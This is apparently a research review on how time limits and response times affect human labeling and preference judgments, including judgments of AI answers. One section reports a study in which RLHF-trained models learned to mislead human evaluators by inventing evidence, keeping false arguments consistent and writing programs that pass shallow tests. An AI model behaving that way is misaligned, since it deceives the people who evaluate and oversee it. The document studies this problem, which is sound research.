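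The 30 workers in the experiment studied photographs of ten dog breeds and had to pass an untimed test. Each then labeled 250 new photographs. Lim and colleagues randomly assigned the workers to see each photograph for 100, 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds, with ten per group. The limit applied only to viewing, so workers could take as long as they liked to pick a breed.

Accuracy was 88.3% with a viewing time of 100 milliseconds, 97.8% with 1,000 and 96.0% with 2,500, when two easily confused terrier breeds were counted as one. 100 milliseconds was clearly too short, but the small drop between 1,000 and 2,500 could easily be chance because each group had only ten people.

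Every group in the experiment had a time limit, so for a comparison without one, Lim and colleagues used an older dataset in which people sorted small, blurry pictures into broad categories such as frogs and trucks. The 1,000-millisecond group was about as accurate as the people in that dataset. But the pictures, the categories and the way of recruiting workers all differed, so this is weak evidence of how much accuracy people lose under a limit. The comparison between the three randomized groups is better evidence.

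Accuracy fell much more for some photographs than for others. When the dog was small in the frame, it fell from 95.0% at 1,000 milliseconds to 68.8% at 100. An employer could therefore find an average of 88% tolerable even though almost a third of the labels for one kind of image were wrong. The equivalent for AI answers might be a short false statement in the middle of a long, otherwise good reply, although nobody has tested this.

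### Why a limit can cost so little

The simplest reason is that people had time to spare. Rahbariasl's participants used an average of 17 seconds when they had 60, so much of the time removed by the shorter limits was time they weren't using. This also helps explain why accuracy fell by about one point for excerpts and three for full documents. With a 60-second limit, people spent 12.7 seconds on an excerpt and 21.4 on a full document, so a 15-second limit interfered more with the full documents. People choosing snacks had hardly any time to spare, since they were already deciding in about half a second, and deciding 148 milliseconds faster came with a much larger loss of accuracy.

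Time limits might also keep people's attention on the task. Maddalena suggests that people get distracted when they have plenty of time, and that generous limits attract lazy workers. In the untimed experiment, judgments that took 5 to 25 seconds agreed best with the answer key, and those that took much longer agreed less. Lim and colleagues suspect that boredom hurt the group with the longest viewing time, in which four of the ten workers complained that the task was too slow. They also cite earlier research in which students' reading comprehension improved under mild time pressure and declined under severe pressure.

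But the evidence for this explanation is thin. People may take longer on a document because it is hard, in which case the slow judgments would be worse even if everyone concentrated perfectly. The complaints in the dog experiment came from people who had to wait before answering, whereas an ordinary time limit lets people answer early. And Rahbariasl's participants reported that concentrating was slightly harder with 15 seconds than with 60. They worked in a private laboratory, though, and a limit may help concentration more for someone working at home with a phone nearby.

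The difficulty of the material matters too. Rahbariasl's results by topic loosely fit the drift-diffusion model's prediction that hurrying reduces accuracy most at moderate difficulty. Accuracy was 85% with both 15 and 60 seconds on railway accidents, the easiest topic. On whether radio waves cause brain cancer, the hardest topic, it was 68% with 15 seconds and 67% with 60. Accuracy on police dogs, a moderately difficult topic, was 67% with 15 seconds and 75% with 60. But two other moderately difficult topics showed little or no consistent loss, and each of these percentages comes from only 16 people.

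Lim and colleagues make a related argument from the older image dataset, where about 95% of people took longer on the pictures they got wrong than on those they got right. A time limit doesn't reduce accuracy on a difficult picture that someone would mislabel however long they looked. That would be true of some pictures but not of the small dogs, which people recognized well once they had a full second.

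Employers can also combine several hurried judgments. If three people each have a 70% chance of being right, as in Rahbariasl's 15-second condition, and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right 78% of the time. They would take 27 seconds in total, while one person with a 60-second limit would take 17 seconds and be right 72% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult documents.

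Lim and colleagues tested a stricter vote, which kept a label only if at least two thirds of the sampled workers agreed on it. With three workers, the labels it kept were 99.6% accurate even at 100 milliseconds. However, only 161 of the 250 photographs received a label, compared with 212 at 1,000 milliseconds, so much of the loss was now in missing labels rather than wrong ones. An employer can send the unlabeled photographs back for a longer look, as Lim and colleagues recommend, but this uses up some of the time that the limit saved.

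Voting helps less with preference labels, because most comparisons in large datasets have only one label, and a majority vote recovers the direction of a preference but not its strength.

The time limits in these experiments were also gentle because participants could still answer after the material was hidden, whereas some of the rating work described earlier expires without pay. People who expect to lose their pay for a late answer might answer well before the deadline to be safe, or guess at the last moment. Experiments that accept late answers can't measure how much accuracy people lose by doing this.

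### Time limits on judging AI answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged AI answers under a time limit and did badly. The study tested whether training a model on human approval makes it more accurate or only makes its answers seem right. It used two small models that are now several generations old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs.

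For the questions, 35 people experienced in careful reading had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and they could see the passage and the model's argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people would take about 15 minutes to read. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronics had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Participants earned a bonus for correct judgments.

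Training raised people's approval of the models' outputs by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
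| Questions, general votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these settings, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained models had become better at inventing evidence, keeping false arguments consistent and writing programs that passed the few tests people tried.

Wen and colleagues didn't try other time limits, so their experiment can't show how much the limits contributed to the increase. The limits don't explain it by themselves, because they were the same before and after training. Training labels made in a hurry weren't necessary for the effect, since the reward for the first setting came from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit.

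Still, two facts suggest that more time would have helped. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and about nine of the ten minutes on the programs, so they had little or none of the spare time that protected Rahbariasl's participants. People who read without a time limit also produced the answer key for the questions, so careful readers could find the right answers, although they had no model arguing for the wrong one.

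In an earlier experiment that varied the limit on a similar task, extra time made little difference. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges chose between answers to questions about a text, some of them with the help of arguments and quoted snippets. They had 60 seconds in the first round. After several judges complained that they couldn't read the arguments in time, the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half of the examples in the next round, and later 120 seconds for some. Going from 60 to 90 seconds increased accuracy very slightly. The longer limits helped most when judges had no arguments or snippets to read.

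One explanation is that the arguments were not much use, so extra time to read them didn't help much. Another is that even 120 seconds was far too short for the questions, so accuracy was low under every limit and another half minute barely raised it. A limit can therefore seem harmless either because people had time to spare or because they had far too little. An experiment that compares two limits can't separate these possibilities unless it also includes people who take as long as they want.

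No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people different amounts of time to compare AI answers. The closest in design is *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), which randomly gave people either sufficient or insufficient time for a critical-thinking task, with or without a chatbot's help. The researchers set the time limits after running pilot studies to find out how long the task took, so "insufficient" had a definite meaning. The same method would be easy to use for comparisons of AI answers. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) uses votes between pairs of AI answers, collected from a French government website, but it examines how long the AI takes to respond rather than how long people have to judge.

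Other recent evaluations impose time rules without testing them. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which covers legal work, asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgment, even if they felt a precise answer needed longer. Some documents ran to more than 100 pages, which left less than 12 seconds per page. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) set a minimum instead, discarding any comparison of two medical answers that took less than 10 seconds. In Rahbariasl's study, judgments under a 15-second limit took 9 seconds on average, which is below that minimum.

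Unhurried comparisons of AI writing can take far longer than anything in the document experiments. The annotators in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) read pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. Their median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for one person to 418 for another. One of the fast annotators was a professional reader whose ratings were in line with the others', so speed was not a sign of carelessness. A two-minute limit would hardly affect the quickest annotator on a typical pair, but it would leave the slowest with less than a third of their usual time. An experiment that gave everyone the same limit would therefore average results from people under severe pressure with results from people under almost none.

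## Does a deadline push choices in a particular direction?

When labelers' errors are random, the better output still gets most of the votes. When labelers share a bias, it may not, because the bias pushes most of their mistakes in the same direction. If hurried labelers favor the longer answer, collecting more labels only strengthens the reward model's tendency to score long answers higher.

In experiments, deadlines push choices in particular directions, but the direction depends on the task and sometimes on the person. Hurrying also weakens some biases that one might expect it to strengthen.

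### A head start for one option

The drift-diffusion model can represent a bias as a starting point, s, other than zero. If s is positive, the option at the upper barrier needs less evidence to win. The probability of choosing that option is

$$P(+) = \frac{1-e^{-2v(a+s)}}{1-e^{-4va}}$$

The formula comes from the average of e^(−2vx), where x is the current evidence. Drift and noise have equal and opposite effects on this average, so at the moment of decision it still equals its starting value, e^(−2vs). At that moment, e^(−2vx) is e^(−2va) if the evidence has reached the upper barrier and e^(2va) if it has reached the lower one. Weighting these two values by P(+) and 1 − P(+), setting their sum equal to e^(−2vs), and solving for P(+) gives the formula. When s = 0, it reduces to the earlier formula for an unbiased labeler.

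Suppose a labeler mildly prefers the option at the lower barrier (v = −0.5) but gives the other one a head start of s = 0.25. With a = 1, they choose the worse option 39% of the time. If hurrying lowers a to 0.5, they choose it 65% of the time. The table shows these rates for other preference strengths.

| Preference strength | No head start, a = 1 | No head start, a = 0.5 | Head start, a = 1 | Head start, a = 0.5 |
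|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 39% | 65% |
| 1 | 12% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| 2 | 2% | 12% | 5% | 36% |

Hurrying can push the error rate above 50% only when there is a head start, and a majority vote is then wrong more often than a single labeler. If 101 labelers with v = −0.5 and this head start voted independently, the majority would be wrong about 1% of the time when unhurried (a = 1) and about 99.9% of the time when hurried (a = 0.5). A reward model trained on many of their unhurried labels would learn a score gap of 0.45 in favor of the better option, compared with a gap of 1 from an unbiased labeler. If trained on their hurried labels, it would learn a gap of 0.62 in favor of the worse option.

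This calculation assumes that the head start stays the same size when the barriers move closer. If it shrank in proportion to the distance between them, the hurried labeler would choose the worse option 51% of the time instead of 65%.

It also matters that the bias is in the starting point. A labeler who thinks length is a merit will instead count it as evidence throughout the decision, which puts the bias in the drift. Suppose the quality of the two answers gives a drift of −0.5 and the extra length of the worse one adds 0.75, for a total of +0.25. The labeler then picks the longer, worse answer 62% of the time at a = 1 and 56% at a = 0.5. Hurrying weakens this bias because it moves all choices toward 50%. So whether a deadline strengthens a bias depends on how the bias enters the decision, which experiments have to establish case by case.

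### Sharing money in two seconds

The clearest evidence for a head start comes from *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018). In the study, 102 people each made 200 choices about sharing money with an anonymous partner. In one example, the chooser could take 95 and leave the partner 18, or take 85 and leave the partner 21. Each person made 50 choices with a two-second limit, 50 after a required ten-second wait, and 100 with no time constraint.

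Chen and Krajbich summarized each person's generosity with a number, β. They assumed that people value an option at their own payoff minus β times the gap between that payoff and the other person's. In the example, the generous option costs the chooser 10 and narrows the gap by 13, so a person with a β above about 0.77 would choose it.

People who were generous without a time limit became more generous under time pressure (p = 0.024), and selfish people became more selfish (p = 0.041). The ten-second delay made selfish people less selfish (p = 0.004). It also seemed to make generous people less generous, but that change was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

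The time-pressure result is more convincing than the delay result. When researchers sort people into groups using one noisy measurement, both groups tend to look less extreme on the next measurement, even if nobody has changed. This could account for part of the delay effect, but it would tend to shrink the time-pressure effect, in which both groups became more extreme.

An unbiased drift-diffusion model predicts the opposite, that hurrying should make selfish and generous people more alike. If someone has a weak selfish preference (v = 0.2) and no head start, lowering the barrier from 1 to 0.5 reduces their selfish choices from 60% to 55%. A generous person would move toward 50% from the other side. If the selfish person also has a head start of 0.25 toward the selfish option, the same change raises their selfish choices from 71% to 79%. This increase occurs only if the head start is large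 compared with the drift. At v = 1, with the same head start, selfish choices still fall from 94% to 90%, so this kind of bias should make people more extreme mainly on close calls.

To check that people under time pressure were still weighing the options, Chen and Krajbich tested whether response times fell as preference strength rose. They measured preference strength as the difference in value between the two options, using the β estimated for each condition. The relationship was strong both without a time limit (t = −9.71) and with a two-second limit (t = −7.19). If people had acted on reflex under pressure, it should have disappeared or become much weaker. With the enforced delay, the relationship was weak (t = −1.72, p = 0.086), probably because many people had decided before they could answer.

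Chen and Krajbich then fitted the model to the unhurried choices alone. They expected people who had been more selfish under pressure than under delay to start closer to the selfish barrier, and 40 of the 56 did. Of the 46 people who had been more generous under pressure, 30 started closer to the generous barrier. In the group-level fits, the selfish group started about a tenth of the way from neutral to its barrier, and the generous group about a fifth. The head start in the worked example, a quarter of the way at a = 1, is larger than either.

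The main weakness is that nobody fitted the model to the hurried choices, because a deadline distorts the distribution of response times too much. The evidence that head starts cause the effect of pressure is therefore only a correlation across people, though a fairly strong one (0.46). The biased model also predicted new unhurried choices better than the unbiased one, but for the selfish group an ordinary logistic regression predicted them slightly better than both.

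For preference labels, a bias that differs between people is less dangerous than one they share. If half of the labelers lean one way and half the other, a deadline makes their choices differ more but may barely change the pooled vote. The reward model's training data would then contain more disagreement, with no obvious sign that the time limit had caused it.

### Where a head start might come from

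People can lean toward an option from the start because of its category. In *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, Lopez-Persem, Domenech and Pessiglione (2016) had 24 people rate foods, music and magazines and then choose between items from two announced categories. When two items had equal ratings, people chose the one from the category they generally preferred (pop over jazz, for example) about 66% of the time. Overall, they were 357 milliseconds faster when they chose the item from their preferred category. A model in which the decision's starting point shifted in proportion to the preference between categories explained the pattern best.

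The bias was larger in faster choices, as we would expect if one option had a head start. No one was under a deadline, however, so this is evidence about people who happened to choose quickly. A labeler who recognizes which AI system wrote an answer, or who generally likes bulleted answers, could have a similar head start, but this is extrapolating from choices about snacks and music.

### Safe bets and risky ones

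*Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* (Couto, van Maanen and Lebreton, 2020) tested whether hurrying always strengthens people's usual tendencies, which would push habitual risk-takers toward risk. Participants chose between lotteries, such as a 65% chance of €6.95 or a 35% chance of €9.15. One group saw lotteries that favored the safe option about 70% of the time, and another saw lotteries that favored the risky option equally often. Before each choice, participants received an instruction to be thoughtful, fast or both.

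Both groups chose the safe option more often under time pressure. The estimated effect implies that a person who chose the safe option half the time under the thoughtful instruction would choose it about 61% of the time under the fast one. The group with attractive safe options is more informative because its choices moved further from 50%. The other group's choices moved toward 50%, which an unbiased model could explain.

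In a second experiment, where the lotteries involved losing money, time pressure had the opposite effect. Someone who otherwise chose the safe option half the time would have chosen it about 36% of the time under pressure. Time pressure therefore made people take fewer risks with gains and more with losses, whichever option they usually chose.

Some other studies found the same pattern. In *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, whose experiments covered more than 1,700 people in three countries, time pressure made people more cautious about gains and more willing to take risks with losses. *No need for more time*, a 2016 paper by Lindner and Rose, summarizes that work but also describes a 2013 study in which pressure left attitudes to gains unchanged and made people more cautious about losses. The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain even for a task as standard as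 choosing between lotteries.

Framing experiments isolate bias more cleanly because both versions of a problem have the same outcomes. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) told people they had a sum such as 60 yuan and could either gamble to keep all of it or accept a certain outcome, worded as "keep 15 yuan" or "lose 45 yuan." People usually prefer the certain outcome under the first wording and the gamble under the second, and a one-second limit strengthened this tendency. The first of the two experiments used data from only 26 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

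Couto and colleagues also found that as the session went on, people increasingly chose whichever type of option they had already chosen most, with or without time pressure. A labeler who has picked the longer answer forty times in a morning might likewise become more likely to pick it again. No one seems to have looked for this bias in labelers.

### Biases that hurrying weakens

Adding an inferior third option can change people's preference between the other two. Suppose a shopper can't decide between a car with good mileage and one with a comfortable ride. A third car that matches the first on mileage but has a worse ride makes the first look better. Psychologists call the third car a decoy, and they call the shift toward the car it resembles the attraction effect. In the related compromise effect, a more extreme third option makes one of the others look like a sensible middle choice.

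Pettibone (2012), in *Testing the effect of time pressure on asymmetric dominance and compromise decoys*, showed students sets of three products for 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds before they chose. In a preliminary study with no time limit, people took about eight seconds, so the longest condition was close to unhurried. The attraction and compromise effects both generally weakened with less time. The attraction effect was statistically significant at four seconds and above, and the compromise effect only at six and eight.

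Hurried people avoided the bias because they hadn't noticed how the options compared, and for the same reason they sometimes chose the worst one. With two seconds to choose, they picked the attraction decoy 19% of the time, compared with 6% when they had eight seconds, even though another product on the screen was at least as good in every respect.

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that the attraction effect is a reasonable response to uncertainty. Suppose you know nothing about options A, B and D except that B is better than D. Three of the six possible rankings fit that fact: B-A-D, B-D-A and A-B-D. B beats A in two of the three, so you should favor B. A person who has no time to notice that B beats D has no reason to favor B over A. A model in which hurrying makes people misread such comparisons closely reproduced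 Pettibone's results.

*Fast then Slow* complicates this account. In its experiments, people had an incentive to choose quickly but could revise their choice later. The attraction effect rose in the first seconds and then fell, in some cases to nothing. The results may differ because the options in *Fast then Slow* had a measurable value, so more thought could reveal the best one. Pettibone had selected products that people found about equally attractive, and *Fast then Slow* reports that the effect persists only when people are nearly indifferent between the options. Hurrying might therefore weaken or strengthen the same bias, depending on how much time people have and whether more thought could reveal a better option.

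Decoys don't arise when labelers compare only two outputs. They could matter when labelers rank several at once.

*No need for more time* (Lindner and Rose, 2016) found no present bias, a special preference for being paid today beyond ordinary impatience, either with or without a five-second limit. Its 144 participants divided €7.50 between an earlier and a later payment under both conditions. Hurrying might be expected to strengthen this bias because many economic theories describe an impulsive self that wants money now and a patient self that needs time to overrule it.

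People also became more patient under time pressure. The estimated annual rate at which they discounted later payments fell from 38.7% to 25.6%. This estimate may not be reliable, because the average share that people allocated to the earlier payment hardly changed, and the difference in discounting was not significant among the 91 people who answered every question in time. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the deadline made people more impulsive.

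Time pressure can also leave a bias unchanged. Makarina, Hübner and Florack (2019), in *Increased Preference and Value of Consumer Products by Attentional Selection*, found that people preferred snacks they had previously searched for on a screen to snacks they had learned to ignore. Adding a deadline did not increase this preference.

### Fast instinct against slow reason

According to a popular account, the mind has a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one, and a deadline keeps people from using the slow one. If that were right, hurried choices would show what people want by instinct, and a company could predict the bias in hurried labels by working out what people instinctively prefer. The alternative is that people use the same process with or without a deadline, and time pressure cuts it short.

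The evidence favors the single process, though not conclusively. People given two seconds to decide how to share money still took longer over close choices, as we would expect if a single process weighs the options. A universal instinct also doesn't easily explain why pressure made some people more generous and others more selfish. The theory could assume that people have different instincts, but then it can't predict the direction of the bias unless researchers first measure each person. Chen and Krajbich accept that a head start might be called an intuition, but they disagree that it belongs to a separate system.

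Couto and colleagues tried to test for two systems directly. If each choice comes from either a fast or a slow process, and pressure changes only how often people use each, then the response-time distribution curves for different levels of pressure should all cross at the same point. The data were about eight times more likely if the curves crossed at different points. But pressure might also speed up each process, which would move the crossing points even if there were two processes, so the result is evidence against only the simplest version of the two-system account. For the habit that grew over the session, the same test weakly favored a separate second process, by three to one.

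Another single-process explanation is the order in which people take in information. In *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tracked mouse movements while 126 people chose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. Most people started processing the amounts before the dates. Under a two-second limit, the share of patient choices rose from 59% to 66%. As with generosity, people who were already patient became more patient, and impatient people became less patient.

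Chen and colleagues then showed people either the amounts or the dates first. Showing the amounts first made people more patient, and showing the dates first made them less patient. This is stronger evidence for head starts than the correlation is, because the researchers controlled the order. It also plausibly explains the greater patience in Lindner and Rose's experiment, where people who ran short of time may have relied more on the amounts.

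What people look at first can depend on the situation. Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, found that hurried people tended to look first at their own payoffs when deciding whether to be generous. *The Games We Play* reports the same in a game where one person alone decides how to share money. But in a game where the outcome depended on the partner's satisfaction with the offer, time pressure made people prioritize the partner's payoff more. A fixed selfish instinct would not produce that reversal. People with little time apparently look first for whatever information seems most useful, and more of them choose before seeing the rest.

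*The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, 2017) describes a similar pattern across many kinds of decisions. Under pressure, people take in less information, take it in faster and concentrate on selected features instead of evaluating each option as a whole. The paper also cites studies in which pressure made people rely more on stereotypes when judging guilt, and show more racial bias when judging whether a suspect held a weapon. Both accounts of the mind can explain those findings. Under either account, the practical question for anyone designing labeling work is what a hurried person will notice, or already believe, before reading properly.

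### Longer answers, left-hand answers and confident ones

Researchers have documented several biases in judgments of AI answers. None of the studies discussed here tested whether a time limit strengthens those biases, so the claims below about deadlines are conjecture based on the experiments with money and products.

Length is the best-documented bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an analysis in which a language model applied a rule that favors longer answers. The rule matched about 57% of the human choices in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, compared with about 50% for guessing. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias of 12.9% in people who judged spoken conversations with AI systems. Neither figure is pure error, since the extra content sometimes makes a longer answer better.

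There are at least three ways in which length could influence a labeler, and hurrying would affect them differently.

| How length influences the choice | What hurrying would probably do |
|---|---|
| The longer answer looks better at a glance, which gives it a head start | Strengthen the bias, especially on close comparisons |
| The labeler sees the length at once but needs time to find mistakes | Strengthen the bias, because the labeler stops before finding them |
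| The labeler values length itself and counts it throughout | Weaken the bias by making choices more random |

Labelers can see which answer is longer before reading either, but they need time to find a false statement in the fourth paragraph. For factual questions, this makes the second row of the table the most plausible and suggests that a tight limit would increase the bias toward longer answers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing AI answers, offers some indirect support. It warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting, but it did not test this by limiting their time. Hurrying could instead favor short answers if labelers resent reading long ones or lose track of them.

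Even a small increase in length bias could matter. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight length skew in the labels. The skew is also difficult to remove afterwards. According to the same paper, two methods that weakened the link between reward and length also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

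Human judges in *MTalk-Bench* showed almost no position bias, but the study did not test time limits. The closest evidence on hurrying comes from Gong and colleagues, who also varied the order of the options. Under time pressure, people facing losses took more risks when the certain option came second. This suggests that order can matter more when people are hurried, but choosing between two amounts of money in one second is very different from comparing two essays.

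If hurrying did strengthen a preference for the left-hand answer, developers could cancel most of the damage by randomizing the sides. For example, a labeler might have a preference of strength 0.5 for the better answer and a head start of 0.25 for whichever answer is on the left. At a = 0.5, they choose the better answer 83% of the time when it is on the left and 35% when it is on the right. The average is 59%, compared with 62% for an unbiased labeler, so randomizing turns the bias into a little extra random error. It can't do the same for a length bias, because an answer is the same length on either side.

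A deadline's effect on the appeal of a confident tone is harder to predict. Labelers can notice tone in the first sentence, so, like length, it might influence them more when they have no time to check the facts. But noticing tone also takes some reading, and *compar:IA* mentions it only as one of the cues that careless users may rely on.

Agreement with the labeler's own opinions may be more likely to give an answer a head start. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research finding that matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted human preferences. Labelers hold their beliefs before they see the answers, much as the people in the money experiment were already inclined to be selfish or generous. If the analogy holds, a deadline would make labelers with opposing views disagree more. If most labelers share a mistaken view, a deadline could also turn a narrow majority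 for the correct answer into a majority for the one that agrees with them.

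## Why would a quick choice mean a strong preference?

Psychologists have long known that people tend to decide faster when they clearly prefer one option. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites a 1937 study of favorite colors that found this, and notes that the pattern appears even when people judge which of two numbers is larger. People deliberate longest when it matters least which option they pick, because they don't know in advance that the options are close, and finding out takes longer than noticing a clear difference.

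The drift-diffusion model turns this pattern into a formula for preference strength.

### Net votes per unit of time

Let Y be +1 if the labeler picks output A and −1 if they pick B. The average of Y is the probability of picking A minus the probability of picking B, which the model's choice formula makes equal to tanh(av). The mean decision time is (a/v)·tanh(av). Dividing one by the other gives

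$$\frac{E[Y]}{E[T]} = \frac{\tanh(av)}{(a/v)\tanh(av)} = \frac{v}{a}$$

The labeler's net votes for A per unit of decision time equal their preference strength divided by their barrier. Suppose a labeler with barrier a = 1 and preference strength v = 1 judges the same pair 100 times. On average, they pick A 88 times and B 12 times, which gives 76 net votes in 76 units of decision time, a ratio of 1. With v = 3, they would cast about 99.5 net votes in 33 units of time, a ratio of 3.

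This identity fails if the starting point s is not zero. A nonzero s adds s/(a·E[T]) to the ratio, so a labeler who starts closer to the boundary for A appears to prefer A even if they have no preference.

We also need to average Y and T separately before dividing. If we instead averaged Y/T across labels, a few very quick decisions would dominate. For the labeler with a = 1 and v = 1, the result would be about 1.7 instead of 1.

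### Where response times add the most

Suppose a = 1 and we want to tell a preference of strength 3 from one of strength 4. The labeler picks the better option 99.75% of the time at strength 3 and 99.97% at strength 4, so nearly every set of labels will be unanimous for both pairs. The mean decision times are 0.33 and 0.25, which are much easier to tell apart.

The table shows roughly how many labels we would need on each pair for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. We assume that we can observe decision times exactly.

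| Preference strengths to tell apart | Labels needed, using only choices | Labels needed, using only decision times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | 33 | 850 |
| 1 and 2 | 48 | 23 |
| 3 and 4 | 2,450 | 31 |

When two options are nearly tied, choices provide almost all the information about the preference. A small preference raises the preferred option's share of the vote from 50% to 73% but shortens the mean decision time only from 1.00 to 0.92. When the preference is strong, that share is already close to 100% and can barely rise, while decision times keep falling. Times can't replace choices completely, though, because if neither option has a head start, someone who strongly prefers A takes as long on average as someone who prefers B just as strongly.

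The theory in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* supports the same conclusion. The information in a choice is proportional to a² times the variance of Y, which, with a = 1, falls from 1 at a tie to 0.01 at v = 3. The corresponding quantity for choices and times together depends on the mean decision time, which falls only to 0.33. The paper gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost everything. The skips are identical as choices, but a customer who hesitates before skipping a jacket probably likes it more than one who skips it at once.

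Response times are more useful when a labeler is more cautious, because a higher barrier makes more of their choices nearly unanimous. Those choices show more reliably which option is preferable, but on clear-cut pairs it is hard to tell how strong the preference is without the response time.

### Ranking people who gave the same answer

Even if all of this is true in the model, it would be useless in practice if other causes of delay were large enough to hide the effect of preference strength. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested this with choices about gambles, delayed payments and sharing money. In their opening example, Anne and Bob both turn down $25 today for $40 in two weeks, but Anne takes 5 seconds to decide and Bob takes 10. Anne is probably more patient, since the later payment seems to have been an easier choice for her.

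In one experiment, 61 people each made 30 choices about gambles, with no time limit. Everyone's first choice was whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent. Forty-four people refused, and from that choice alone we can infer only that they weigh losses at least that heavily.

Konovalov and Krajbich predicted that the people who refused slowly would be closer to 1.6 than those who refused quickly. They compared the ranking by response time on this one question with a ranking based on all 30 choices. The correlation was 0.43 (p = 0.004), which is high for a single response but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The correlation was similar among the 17 who accepted the gamble (0.41), but with so few people it could easily be chance (p = 0.1).

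Using several questions worked better. Konovalov and Krajbich picked a few of the most extreme questions from three other datasets. Most people chose the same option on these questions, and the researchers kept only those who did so every time. These people's choices on these questions were identical, so only their response times could distinguish them.

| What people chose between | People kept | Correlation of median response time with preferences estimated from all choices |
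|---|---|---|
| Gambles and sure amounts | 19 | 0.50 |
| Payments now and later | 25 | 0.59 |
| Ways to share money, when the other person got more | 26 | 0.50 |
| Ways to share money, when the chooser got more | 20 | 0.84 |

The groups are small, so the difference between 0.50 and 0.84 may not mean much. But all four correlations are statistically significant, even without a correction for people who are slow at everything.

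### Slow choices are easier to reverse

If a slow choice signals a weak preference, people should be more likely to reverse their slow choices when they see the same questions again. In two of the datasets, people saw every question twice. In one experiment, 41 people chose between payments now and later. Those included in the analysis took a median of 1.36 seconds over choices they later reversed and 1.17 seconds over choices they later repeated. In a separate gambling experiment with 39 people, the medians were 2.36 and 1.40 seconds.

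Most of the link between slow choices and reversals could arise because people take longer to answer close questions and change those answers more easily. However, response times still predicted reversals after Konovalov and Krajbich controlled for the estimated difference in value between the options. The simplest drift-diffusion model can't explain that, because wrong choices in that model are no slower than right ones.

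One explanation is that the same question is harder on some occasions than on others, perhaps because different considerations come to mind, and a slow answer is a sign of a hard occasion. Another is that people start out leaning toward the option they usually prefer, so they need more evidence, and therefore more time, to choose against it. Either way, a developer with money to collect some labels again might do well to start with the slow ones.

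### Preferences from times alone

Researchers can even estimate preferences without seeing any choices. Suppose Anne and Bob each take 5 seconds to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks, and nobody records what they chose. When the later payment rises to $50, Anne takes 6 seconds and Bob takes 4. The change made the decision harder for Anne and easier for Bob, so Anne was leaning toward the $25 and Bob toward the later payment.

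Estimating preferences from response times takes many questions when the data are real and noisy. Konovalov and Krajbich took the slowest tenth of each person's choices, calculated the preference that would have made the person indifferent on each of those questions, and averaged the results. The correlations between these estimates and estimates based on choices ranged from 0.44 to 0.71. Fitting a drift-diffusion model to all of the response times did slightly worse, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.57. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann describe earlier research by Chabris and colleagues on delayed payments, in which estimates from response times alone were almost as predictive as estimates from choices.

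To use this method, researchers must know which preference would make a person indifferent between the two options in each question. They can easily calculate this for a choice between $25 today and $40 later, but not for a choice between two poems about a goldfish. For AI answers, it is more realistic to use response times alongside choices than instead of them.

### Do response times improve predictions?

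A correlation between response times and preferences estimated from choices shows that response times contain some of the same information as choices. They are worth recording alongside choices only if they also add new information. The usual test is whether they help predict choices that weren't used to fit the model.

*Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (Clithero, 2018) reports two experiments in which a drift-diffusion model fitted to choices and response times predicted new choices better than a logistic model, the standard method for choices alone. The drift-diffusion model also predicted how long the new choices would take. An earlier conference abstract, *Using a neuroeconomic model of the decision process improves out-of-sample predictions*, reports that the improvement was substantial for pairs of intermediate difficulty but small when the options were very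 similar or very different in value.

This is consistent with the argument that response times help most with strong preferences, because Clithero was predicting choices. When one option is far better, any reasonable model predicts that people will choose it. Knowing whether the gap between the options is 6 or 8 doesn't change that prediction, though it would matter to someone deciding whether to accept a gamble. Counting correct predictions can therefore leave out much of what response times contribute.

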